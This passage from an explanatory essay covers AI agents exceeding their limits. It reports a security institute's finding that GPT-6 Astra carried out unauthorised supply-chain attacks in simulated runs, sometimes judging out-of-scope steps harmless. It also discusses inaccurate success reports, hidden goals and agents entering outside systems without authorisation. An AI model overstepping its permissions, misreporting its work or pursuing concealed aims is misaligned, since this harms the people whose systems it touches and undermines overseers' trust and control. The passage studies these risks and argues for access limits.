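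A habit of finishing tasks fits these reports well, because a model that persists through technical problems can also keep going when it should stop and ask. The habit doesn't explain the inaccurate reports, but pressure to score well might, if training rewarded answers that looked like success. The press accounts give neither rates nor transcripts, so it remains possible that the model was pursuing a goal of its own, and good behaviour alone wouldn't rule that out. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other aims may behave well when that serves them.

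The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the model on which OpenAI launched Dots, on simulated computer-security tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes Astra reasoned that a step was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that no rule expressly forbade it.

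The model may have been partly role-playing, because it might have realised that it was in a simulation, where an attack would hurt nobody. The institute acknowledges this possibility. It also ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards. But AI agents also entered real outside systems without authorisation several times in 2026, in at least one case while trying to complete a test.

A long-running assistant has many chances to make the same mistake. If an assistant ran 48 times a day and overstepped in one run in 1,000, it would overstep about once every three weeks. More precise instructions would help a model that misunderstands its limits, but would do less for one that recognises a limit and then finds a reason to ignore it. A read-only connection to the consultant's mailbox would stop either model from writing to her clients.
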